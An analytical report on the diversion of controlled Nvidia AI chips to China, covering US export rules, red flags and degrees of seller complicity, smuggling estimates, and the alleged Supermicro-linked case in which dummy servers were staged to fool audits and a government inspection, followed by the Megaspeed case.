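# Complicity of Server Makers, Distributors and Data-Center Operators in AI Chip Diversion

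## How AI servers reach their users, and what counts as complicity

AI chips are processors built for the huge number of parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China and a number of other countries, because the same chips can support weapons design, military planning and intelligence work. Chips have reached China anyway through diversion, the usual term for moving controlled chips, or servers that contain them, to a user or country that the export rules bar.

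Some diverters are outsiders who lie to honest suppliers. Others have help from an insider, someone whose job or contract gives them lawful access to the hardware, its records or its inspection. An insider can be a salesman at a server maker, a distributor or a data-center manager. Insiders are a particular problem because exporters and governments depend on them to report where the chips are.

### From Nvidia to the tenant

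A server bound for a data center in Malaysia might contain eight Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). Nvidia designs the GPUs, and contract manufacturers, mostly in Taiwan, make them. Nvidia records each GPU's serial number and which server maker bought it, and can compare its sales with what that company says it has built.

The GPUs next go to a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell. Its workers mount them in a chassis with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and cooling, then test the server and give it its own serial number. Its sales staff record who ordered the server, who is paying for it, where it will be installed and who the stated end user is (the party that is supposed to use the hardware). Few parties later in the supply chain hold both the technical and the commercial records, so the server maker's compliance staff are in the best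 position to notice something wrong, and a corrupt colleague there is especially damaging.

Many customers buy through a reseller, a company that buys servers and sells them on. The reseller may store the servers briefly, or never handle them if the server maker ships directly to the customer. Either way, the reseller deals with the customer and enters the end user's name and address on the forms, which may be all the server maker knows about the customer. The server maker can still phone the named end user, look up the company's registration or send someone to the site.

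A freight forwarder then takes the crate to the airport. For a shipment from the United States, the exporter or its agent files an electronic declaration with the government. If the export needs no licence, the declaration carries the letters NLR, which BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, defines as a certification that no licence is required. The forwarder mostly copies the destination from papers that others supplied. Customs officers can open the crate, but they learn only what it contains at that time. A server assembled in Taiwan and flown to Malaysia generates customs entries in both places but no US export declaration, even where US rules apply to it.

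In Malaysia, the data-center operator installs the server and writes the deployment record, which ties the machine to a site and a user. Sometimes two companies share this role, with one owning the servers and the other renting out the building. The supplier's engineers can visit, and so can US officials conducting an end-use check to confirm that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. But the operator controls access and chooses which hall to show, and an inspector who does not test the machines may be looking at dummy servers, which are non-working replicas.

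The end user may rent computing capacity from a data-center operator and use it over a network, without ever holding the hardware. This arrangement is known as remote access. The operator writes the contract and keeps the usage logs, and few outsiders can check either.

### What the US controls cover

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations still apply to an item after it leaves the United States, so they cover a sale from Malaysia to China, and even a transfer within Malaysia if the end user or end use changes. They also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

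Performance determines which chips fall under the strictest controls. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2023. Servers that contain such chips are also controlled.

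An exporter of a controlled chip must then check the destination, the parties and the intended use. China belongs to a group of countries under US arms embargoes, and exports there need a licence. So do exports to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries, even if its data center is elsewhere. Separate rules cover exports for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, whatever the country.

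Malaysia was in none of the restricted groups, so an American server maker could sell servers to a Malaysian company and mark the export NLR (no licence required). Sending the same servers to Shenzhen required a licence that BIS would normally refuse. On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and extended the licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries with a high risk of diversion. An earlier plan for worldwide licensing, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never came into use. BIS has also allowed capped sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents.

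An exporter could ship servers to Malaysia without a licence unless it knew that they would travel on to China. An unlicensed shipment could therefore be legal or illegal depending on what somebody at the seller knew, even if the contents, price and paperwork were the same.

### Knowledge and red flags

BIS defines knowledge more broadly than ordinary speech does, so a seller can "know" where a server is going without being certain. The definition includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, and investigators can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them.

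The same test appears in American anti-bribery law. In *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* (2024), the practitioners Carlson and Huneke compare the two regimes and phrase the test as a question to the defendant, "What did you really think was happening?" They cite a 2011 bribery case built on circumstantial evidence. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in the country and that privatization there was especially prone to it. He had also seen press reports about his partner's past conduct and had put shell companies between them. Carlson and Huneke expect BIS to use its published warnings in the same way, as evidence of what a seller must have noticed.

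Those warnings are red flags, facts about an order that should make the seller ask questions before shipping. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller who sees no red flag can generally take the customer's word and ship. If information that reaches the firm contains a red flag, the seller must inquire and weigh the answers. If doubt remains, it must drop the deal or refer the matter to BIS. The seller also may not deliberately avoid such information, which BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a company whose sales force tells customers not to discuss the real end use.

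The general list is old and still useful. It includes a customer with little business background, one who offers cash where financing would be normal, one who turns down routine installation, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added eleven flags for AI chips, in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Several concern the buyer's history and identity:

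- The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or its purchases rose sharply after that date.
- It has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- Its address is close to that of a company on a US restricted-party list, or turns out to be a law office or a virtual office.
- The seller cannot establish where the parent company has its headquarters.

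Other red flags concern where the chips will run, such as when no one can give an installation address or the data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space. It is also a red flag if a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

BIS also tells sellers to check when the customer was founded, trace its owners, and get a written statement from the data center that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the site can run the servers. Sites able to run ten megawatts or more of such servers deserve a closer look.

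Some of these flags will fit honest firms, because the AI cloud business is young and many real customers had no reason to buy such chips before October 2022. That is tolerable, since the seller only has to ask questions when a flag appears. The larger weakness is that most of the answers are documents from the customer or the data center, so a dishonest buyer with a friend at the data center can supply every document on the list. BIS recommends a site visit or an independent auditor only as best practice.

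### Four degrees of involvement

A seller whose servers end up in China may have been deceived, acted carelessly, deliberately avoided the truth, or conspired. These four descriptions correspond fairly well to the offences in BIS's *Part 764*, which covers violations and penalties, but they are not legal categories.

Suppose that a three-month-old Malaysian company with no data center orders 100 eight-GPU servers from an American reseller. At around ten kilowatts each, the servers need about a megawatt of power, not counting cooling. The order raises several red flags, and the reseller has to ask about them.

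Suppose the reseller does ask, and the buyer sends a signed lease and a letter from a data center in Johor confirming the space and the power. The reseller finds the data center's telephone number independently and calls, but the employee who answers is in on the scheme and confirms everything. The reseller ships the servers, and they go to China. Although the reseller was deceived, it could still be penalized, because under the basic offence in Part 764, BIS can seek a civil penalty for an unlicensed export without proving what anyone knew. But records of these checks would count for a good deal in the reseller's favour.

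In another version of this case, there is no letter and no call. The installation address is blank, the order goes from a sales clerk to a shipping clerk, and nobody connects the blank field with the size of the order. The seller is careless for not asking about the address, but whether it had knowledge in the legal sense is harder to settle. BIS warns that a firm that goes ahead despite unexplained red flags risks a finding that it had knowledge, yet a person can hardly consciously disregard something he never noticed. The seller could realistically face a civil penalty, but a criminal conviction would require prosecutors to show that somebody acted willfully.

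That changes if the sales manager notices the blank address and emails a colleague that they had better not ask about it until the quarter closes. Although nobody has told him about China, he has seen the relevant fact and chosen not to learn more, which is the conduct the definition of knowledge was written to cover.

Conspiracy requires the manager to agree to the plan. Suppose the buyer tells him that the servers are for a company in Shenzhen, and he suggests naming a data center that would look legitimate on the form. By doing so, he joins the plan and helps prepare a false statement to the government, which is a separate violation. According to BIS, the maximum criminal penalty for willful violations is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

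The law does not match this idea of complicity exactly. A manager who hears that servers are going to Shenzhen, says nothing and ships them may not have agreed to anything, but selling an item with knowledge of a coming violation is itself an offence. The offence also covers people who store, transport, finance or forward the goods with that knowledge. BIS treats every statement made to it as continuing, so a reseller who honestly named the end user in March and learns in June that the servers have gone elsewhere must report the change in writing at once.

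The invoice and the shipping label could be identical in all four versions. The versions differ in a telephone call, an email and a conversation, so prosecutors rely heavily on private messages. For the same reason, a claim about what a seller knew should be treated as unproven until there is a guilty plea or a verdict.

### When a company answers for its employees

If the manager in the example conspires, the reseller is not necessarily a conspirator too. BIS says only that an employee's knowledge "can be imputed" to the firm, and adds that a firm with no procedure for getting such knowledge to senior officials may be blinding itself. The limits of imputation are unsettled. BIS once charged a company called Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge, and Export Law Blog observed that the regulations don't specify when a company knows something or whether it knows everything that any of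 its employees knows.

Criminal law is clearer and rather harsh. Under a doctrine that goes back to a 1909 Supreme Court decision, *New York Central*, federal courts hold a company liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A salesman who diverts servers by selling them will often meet both conditions, because selling is his job and the company books the revenue. The company can be liable even if he forged the customer's papers and lied to its compliance department. Its position is much stronger if he steals servers from the warehouse and sells them for his own profit.

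In practice, much depends on what prosecutors choose to do and how the company behaves once it learns of the diversion. BIS counts voluntary disclosure in a company's favour if senior management authorized it and the government had not already begun an inquiry based on information from another source. Deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant violation counts against the company. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which could be far worse than a fine for a server maker with customers worldwide.

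### How many chips are diverted

Nobody has a count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Most later work builds on the estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It gives a range for 2024 of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many times and collects the results. The simulation covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers or chip makers, and send part of the hardware on to China.

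The most complete later estimate comes from *Diversion and resale*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026. Its median estimate of the total through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would give the same computing power), with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Remote access to chips outside the country is not included.

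Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. For the diversion estimate, it listed the publicly alleged cases, discounted them for false or overstated claims, and scaled the result up for cases that never became public, which gave a median of 530,000. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each one handles and added an allowance for chips that bypass the market, which gave 700,000. The final figure combines the two, with more weight on diversion. The agreement between the two estimates is somewhat less reassuring than it looks, because some of the same chips probably appear in both and the resale model uses several inputs from CNAS.

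| Period | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents (90% range) | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total through 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The ChinaTalk figures come from its analyst Aqib Zakaria, who projected the CNAS estimate forward. Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models.

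The largest source of uncertainty in the estimate is the detection rate, the share of all diversion that becomes public. Epoch AI assumes a rate between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, so the true total could be anywhere from 1.25 to 10 times the known one. It drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud to choose these figures. This is reasonable when there is no data on chip smuggling itself, but it is still a guess by analogy.

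Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI later compared customs figures for 2024 and 2025 and found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs figures from two countries often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so the gap supports the larger estimates without proving them. Researchers who require documents for each shipment find far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that works from public records, traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million together, and says this is almost certainly an undercount.

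The public cases also vary widely in size. The alleged diversions and missing chips in Epoch AI's list total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The prosecution linked to Supermicro (141,000) and the case of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000) make up roughly nine tenths of that. No court has established the facts in either case. Epoch AI's model therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the Supermicro servers diverted to China, and its range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

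## Insiders at a server maker: the Supermicro-linked prosecution

The larger of those two cases is *United States v. Liaw*, before Judge Edgardo Ramos in federal court in Manhattan. Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later. Prosecutors accuse a Supermicro co-founder, a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside contractor of sending Supermicro servers to China through a customer in Southeast Asia, and of filling warehouses with dummy servers when inspectors came to look for the real ones. The contractor has pleaded guilty. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the manager is a fugitive, so most of the government's account has not been tested in court.

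### The people and the route

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw founded Supermicro in 1993 with Charles Liang, now its chairman and chief executive, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. When the court unsealed the indictment, Liaw was senior vice president for business development and a board member. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the case, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, identifies Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang as a general manager in the Taiwan office. Supermicro's first statement, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), instead calls him a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor, whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

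According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian business, which the indictment calls Company-1, what to order from Supermicro. Company-1 acted as a pass-through company, ordering the servers for someone else while appearing on paper as the end user.

Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, and nobody involved had a licence to export them to China.

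The route was ordinary until the servers reached Company-1. Whether a sale needed a licence depended on what the seller knew, and at Supermicro the people selling the servers were best placed to know.

Company-1 was Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million of purchases, according to Gerut (2026) in the Fortune article *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. Over 2024 and 2025 it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The March announcement doesn't quantify how much of the rest was diverted, so $2.5 billion is better read as an upper limit on the value diverted.

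The rush that spring was probably an attempt to get ahead of new export restrictions. In January 2025 Liaw texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he promised delivery of an order of B200s by February and again urged speed before May 13. Gerut links the deadline to new export restrictions from the Trump administration, but they look like the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to apply from mid-May. Exports to China already needed a licence, but the rule threatened the licence-free sales to Southeast Asia on which the whole route depended.

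Even so, the text incriminates Liaw only if he knew who the real customers were. A salesman with a genuine customer in Southeast Asia would also have hurried to ship before a licence requirement took effect.

### End-user papers and shipping holds

Supermicro's compliance staff had to approve orders of this size, and they did so based on documents naming Company-1 as the end user. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives falsified those documents. A Supermicro co-founder also backed the sale.

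The compliance staff became suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a footnoted reading of the indictment in *United States v. Liaw*, recounts that they put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's purchases rose. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. The staff also wanted to know where Company-1 could put so many machines, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases showing that it had enough data-center space.

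A compliance hold can't reliably stop a shipment if a senior vice president with a board seat can overrule the compliance department or pressure it into lifting the hold. Whether Liaw gave orders, applied pressure or only passed along false leases will matter at his trial. It also matters for Supermicro, because each possibility implies a different weakness in the company. A company can fix the first two by letting only the compliance department release a held shipment, and by requiring that any appeal go to independent directors and be recorded in writing.

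The false leases are a different problem, because an honest compliance officer with full authority could still believe them. To check a lease, the officer has to ask someone whom neither the sales team nor the customer supplied. The landlord is the obvious choice but may be part of the scheme, and the electricity supplier is harder to recruit. If all of the roughly 2,100 machines that Company-1 later claimed to be storing had eight GPUs, they would need about 21 megawatts before cooling, at around ten kilowatts each. Chang could help to fake a lease, but not the large grid connection that a site of that size needs.

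The source of the customer's money was another possible lead. The footnoted account of the indictment describes payments passing through banks in New York. A seller can ask a customer that spends $100 million in one year and far more in the next for audited accounts or a letter from its lender. Those documents might have shown if the funds came from the eventual buyers in China, though a broker can put companies between the buyer and the payment just as he can between the buyer and the servers. Still, a finance department that asked about the source of funds would have been using information that did not come through Liaw or Chang.

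### The company's two audits

Supermicro's compliance team started an audit of Company-1 in late 2024. According to the indictment as Gerut describes it, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who was a Supermicro employee. With a friendly auditor, the defendants did not need a convincing warehouse. This is probably the easiest failure in the case to fix. The compliance department, or an outside firm it hires, should choose the auditor and not tell the sales office who it is until the visit.

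The company planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were in China, and Sun and Chang had dummy servers placed in Supermicro boxes at Company-1's warehouses. Sun planned for about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Afterwards he texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

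The figure of 2,107 comes from Sun's message. It is roughly consistent with the Justice Department's statement that the defendants staged "thousands" of dummy servers, although Gerut reports hundreds. Some of the 2,107 units may not have been replicas.

It is also unclear how closely anyone from Supermicro looked. The indictment alleges that Supermicro's compliance employee was elsewhere during the audit, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. If so, the replicas may have been almost unnecessary, because the people left to count the boxes had a strong incentive to report a full warehouse. Supermicro could have sent two auditors from different offices and forbidden them to accept hospitality from the customer. It could also have required live video from the warehouse floor, with a colleague in California choosing which boxes to open.

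Even a diligent auditor who stayed all day and counted every box would have relied on cartons, labels and the outward shape of the machines, all of which the defendants controlled. Serial-number stickers would not have reliably identified the servers, because a sticker can be moved from one machine to another.

Switching the machines on would have revealed far more. A working server can report its own serial number and those of its GPUs, which a replica can't do. Supermicro had built the real servers, so it could have compared the reported numbers with its factory records. A skilled person could make a working server report a false number, but would then need a working server for each one being faked, and those are much more expensive to keep in a warehouse than replicas.

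An auditor can test a random sample instead of all 2,107 units. If a fraction *f* of the units are replicas and the auditor tests *n* of them, the chance of missing every replica is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If every unit is a replica, one test is enough. If half are replicas, five tests have about a 3 percent chance of missing them all, and if one in ten is a replica, 29 tests have about a 5 percent chance. The calculation assumes that the auditor picks the units, preferably by drawing serial numbers from Supermicro's shipping list on the day of the audit, because a sample chosen by the customer is worthless.

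A warehouse may not have the electrical supply to run an AI server, and the customer might object to anyone unpacking expensive equipment. The auditor could instead have a few randomly chosen machines taken, under supervision, to a site with suitable power. This would not have been a large expense for an account worth $2.5 billion.

The use of warehouses should also have raised suspicion. Company-1 had supposedly bought the servers to use them, and a cloud company has good reason to get AI chips running quickly because they lose value as newer models appear. Honest customers do sometimes have to wait for a building. MarketBeat reported that Supermicro blamed a fall in revenue between the second and third quarters of fiscal 2026 on customers whose sites were not ready. But a customer with thousands of servers in storage should be able to show the unfinished data center. An auditor could have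 asked to see it as well, which would also have tested the leases.

The defendants also needed time to organise a hundred workers, their transport and a supply of replicas. They had that time because they knew when the auditor would come. An unannounced visit might have found empty warehouses, or a crew still unloading.

### The Commerce Department's inspection

In December 2025 a BIS officer conducted a US government end-use check to verify Company-1's purchases. No Supermicro employee chose the inspector, but the check took place in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, where the people who met the officer misrepresented who they were.

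Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the dummy servers from August for the visit. The two brokers unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, put stickers on the replicas and their boxes, and repacked everything in Supermicro's cartons. Surveillance cameras recorded them, and the Justice Department published still images. During the inspection, according to Gerut, Sun called himself "Michael", said he worked for Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

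Sun had arranged the labelled box, the labelled object inside it and the man who could explain them to the officer. The relabelling suggests that the officer expected particular serial numbers, which differed from those on the replicas. Asking to see specific machines is good practice, but it confirms little if the inspector relies on stickers for the serial numbers.

As in August, trying to switch on a single randomly chosen unit would probably have exposed the replicas. A comparison with the earlier audit might also have exposed them if Supermicro's auditor had put a tamper-evident mark on each unit and sent BIS the list. The officer could then have found the same unit with one serial number in August and another in December. A call to the law firm's published number would have shown whether "Michael" was genuine. These steps need no new technology, but they do require BIS and the server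 maker to share records before the visit, without going through the sales staff who look after the customer.

It isn't certain that the deception worked. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection. In the department's December 2026 announcement of the new indictment, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche said the investigation had lasted over a year. It had therefore probably begun by the time of the inspection, and the officer may have had reason to doubt what was in the boxes. The first arrests came about three months after the inspection. If investigators were already watching Company-1, the episode is weaker evidence than it first appears that routine inspections are easy to fool.

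The cameras matter for the same reason, because they recorded the hours of preparation that the officer did not see before the visit. The published account doesn't identify who ran them. If the warehouse's landlord did, the defendants either forgot about the recordings or couldn't reach them. If Company-1 did, investigators needed luck or a cooperative employee, because a buyer that stages dummy servers can also delete its own recordings.

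### The evidence and the pleas

The surveillance video is the strongest public evidence that somebody staged replicas, but it shows only Sun and a broker. Prosecutors rely on messages to show Liaw's role. They say all three defendants used encrypted messaging apps to discuss quantities, delivery locations in China and ways of hiding the scheme from Supermicro's compliance team and the US authorities. Any message in which Liaw discussed a delivery to China would be very hard to explain innocently.

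The messages reporters have quoted from Liaw are more ambiguous. In March 2025 the Company-1 executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about further arrests, and he replied with a row of sobbing-face emojis. Liaw's "That's spectacular!" might also have come from an executive who believed the audit was genuine.

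They are more damaging taken together. A customer who worries about news of chip smuggling is a red flag, and a seller who reassures him and asks for the next order appears to be avoiding the truth. That would support a finding of knowledge under the export rules. But to convict Liaw of conspiracy, prosecutors must show that he joined an agreement to break the law, which will require the messages about China, a witness, or both.

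Prosecutors may have found their witness in Sun, who had pleaded not guilty at his first appearance before Judge Ramos. On 8 October 2026 he changed his plea and admitted four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The March indictment had contained only the first three. Some coverage dates the plea to 9 October, but that is when the papers became public; MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* described them that day as newly unsealed.

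Sun's plea establishes that he conspired with at least one other person to export servers illegally and to obstruct justice, but not that every allegation in the indictment is true. A jury may not treat the plea as proof that Liaw or Chang is guilty, but it could consider Sun's testimony. Sun sent the message about the 2,107 units, and he could tell a jury what he thought Liaw understood by it.

He pleaded guilty under a plea deal, but Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* notes that the terms of any cooperation are undisclosed. The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027, about six months after Liaw's trial is due to begin. Prosecutors often ask to delay sentencing until after a trial when they want the defendant to testify at it, so the date suggests he may be cooperating, though it doesn't confirm this.

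Liaw denies the charges and is free on a $5 million bond. Reports also disagree about his trial date because it has moved. Judge Ramos originally set it for 2 November 2026, the date given in Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*. At a hearing on 10 June, Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena and argued that the company's response might contain documents useful to the defence. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reported from that hearing that the trial had moved to March 2027.

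Chang has never appeared in court. The indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026 charges him and Liaw again, along with Shuwei Shao, who allegedly placed orders for the cloud company Megaspeed. Chang and Shao are fugitives.

### Supermicro's account of itself

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and the indictment does not name it. The company put Liaw and Chang on leave and dismissed Sun as soon as the charges became public, and Liaw resigned from the board the next day. By August none of the three had any relationship with the company. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) told investors that Supermicro appeared to have been a victim of schemes that deceived both its compliance team and federal authorities.

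The government's own account supports much of this. Prosecutors say the defendants staged the August replicas to deceive Supermicro's compliance team. If the whole leadership had been involved, nobody would have needed to rent warehouses and hire forklift operators to fool one department. Fortune (2026) quoted an outside commentator, Rybicki, as saying that compliance had apparently failed to detect the scheme. That seems a little harsh, since the team stopped shipments and asked for audits. Its suspicions were right, but colleagues in sales controlled much of what it could see.

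But deceiving one department does not clear the company, which could still be liable under the *New York Central* doctrine. Selling servers was Liaw's and Chang's job, Supermicro received the revenue, and Jay Clayton, the US attorney who announced the case, said that the defendants had acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". Liaw was also on the company's board. Prosecutors may have decided that the company's cooperation and its compliance staff's efforts outweigh these facts, or they may not have decided yet.

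Supermicro had been prosecuted over its exports before. Between September 2001 and March 2003, it exported servers, motherboards and computer chassis to Iran six times through a distributor in Dubai, without the required licences. BIS alleged that one of its senior sales executives knew or should have known about the embargo. In 2006 the company pleaded guilty in federal court and paid a $150,000 fine, along with civil penalties of $125,400 to BIS and $179,327 to the Treasury Department. The authorities did not charge or name any of the three founders.

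Gerut stresses that in both cases goods allegedly went to a country where sales were legal and then on to one where they were not. The Iran offence is too old and too small to show what Supermicro's managers knew in 2025, but the company had already learned from it, at a cost of about $455,000, that a distributor in a permitted country can be a route to a forbidden one and that its own sales staff might know about it. The company set up an export-control programme as a result.

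The warnings in 2024 are more troubling. That August, the short seller Hindenburg Research, which profits when a company's shares fall, accused Supermicro of evading sanctions and manipulating its accounts, according to The Stack's *Super Micro exec arrested for inappropriate hairdryer use*. Supermicro denied breaching any sanctions. In October its auditor, EY, resigned. Late in the year, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both subpoenaed documents, according to a company filing reproduced in edgar.tools' *Note 13. Commitments and Contingencies*. Meanwhile, the compliance team was starting its audit of Company-1.

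A committee led by the director Susie Giordano reviewed EY's departure and 11 export transactions. It found no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. The alleged scheme was running at the time, as Gerut noted in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). The $510 million of servers that prosecutors trace to China shipped after the review. Eleven transactions is a small sample for a company of Supermicro's size, and the finding is reassuring only if they included Company-1's orders.

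Liaw's history adds to the board's difficulty because he had left Supermicro in 2018 after an accounting scandal, over which the SEC later charged the company and its former chief financial officer. He returned as an adviser in 2021, became a senior executive again in 2022 and rejoined the board in December 2023. The directors chose to give him back the rank that, if the charges are true, helped him get shipments released, though none of this history is evidence of smuggling.

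Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena in June 2026, a month after describing itself on an earnings call as "not a defendant or target". That description may still have been accurate, because prosecutors also subpoena witnesses that hold useful records. The subpoena sought documents about Liaw and the others in the indictment. Prosecutors are not supposed to use a grand jury mainly to prepare for trial on charges they have already brought, so they were presumably considering further charges. These may have been the charges against Shao, who was added to the case in December. The SEC has separately asked for documents about Supermicro's customers, including Company-1.

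Supermicro's board opened its own inquiry after the indictment. Two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, led it with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and forensic accountants from AlixPartners. Supermicro (2026) announced the result on 20 August. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of sales to other customers, and found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion. They also did not find that the company had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or locations.

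The wording is narrow. "Current" excludes Liaw, who had left by then, and "directly" and "known" exclude sales through a pass-through company, which is what the case is about. If the allegations are true, Supermicro sold $2.5 billion in servers to Company-1 without directly selling any to a known restricted party. The finding helps Liang and the rest of the current leadership, and it is the only result of a full inquiry so far, but it does not settle whether the company as a whole should have known.

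Supermicro also said that it had disciplined or dismissed employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct, but it did not explain what they had done. The inclusion of technical support is notable because support engineers are among the first people to hear from whoever is actually running a server. The company did not list compliance among these departments, and said that its compliance personnel had acted in good faith. That is hard to reconcile with the allegation that a compliance employee spent the August audit being entertained by the customer, unless the investigators concluded that the employee was careless or that prosecutors have the episode wrong.

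The announcement mentioned neither the grand jury subpoena nor the four Supermicro employees Taiwanese authorities had detained for questioning in July. "They basically said, 'nothing to see here,'" Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Fortune.

The board says it has adopted all of the inquiry's export-compliance recommendations and that the independent directors will oversee those not yet carried out. Its record on such promises is mixed. The 2024 inquiry recommended that Supermicro immediately replace its chief financial officer, David Weigand, but he was still in the post 20 months later. The company's announcement doesn't list the new recommendations, so outsiders can't tell whether a senior salesman could still get a hold lifted or choose the auditor for his own customer.

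## A cloud operator as buyer: Megaspeed and Nvidia's customer checks

In the new indictment in the Supermicro case, prosecutors add a second buyer and this time name it as Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore. They say a Chinese businessman ordered servers for Megaspeed through his own companies and sent Nvidia chips to China. They have not charged Megaspeed itself, and no court has yet heard the evidence.

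Company-1 allegedly relied on warehouses and false leases. A cloud operator is harder to check because it has a real use for thousands of GPUs, can show visitors a working data center, and writes the deployment records itself. A visitor can see that the company has a business, but not whether it still has every server it bought.

### The company and its purchases

Alice Huang was Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025 and has since left. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reports that the company had no revenue and unclear ownership when Nvidia screened it. Megaspeed operated in Malaysia through a subsidiary, Speedmatrix.

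Megaspeed has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023 for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). That is at most about $35,000 per GPU, a plausible price for a recent data-center model and its share of a server. In eight-GPU servers drawing ten kilowatts each, the chips would need about 170 megawatts before cooling, seventeen times the level at which BIS recommends a closer look at a site. Electricity companies and landlords know about loads of that size, so it should have been possible to check where the chips were without relying on Megaspeed's records.

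Epoch AI lists 111,000 H100-equivalents under Megaspeed, a measure of computing power rather than a count of the GPUs in these purchases. One recent GPU can equal two or more H100s.

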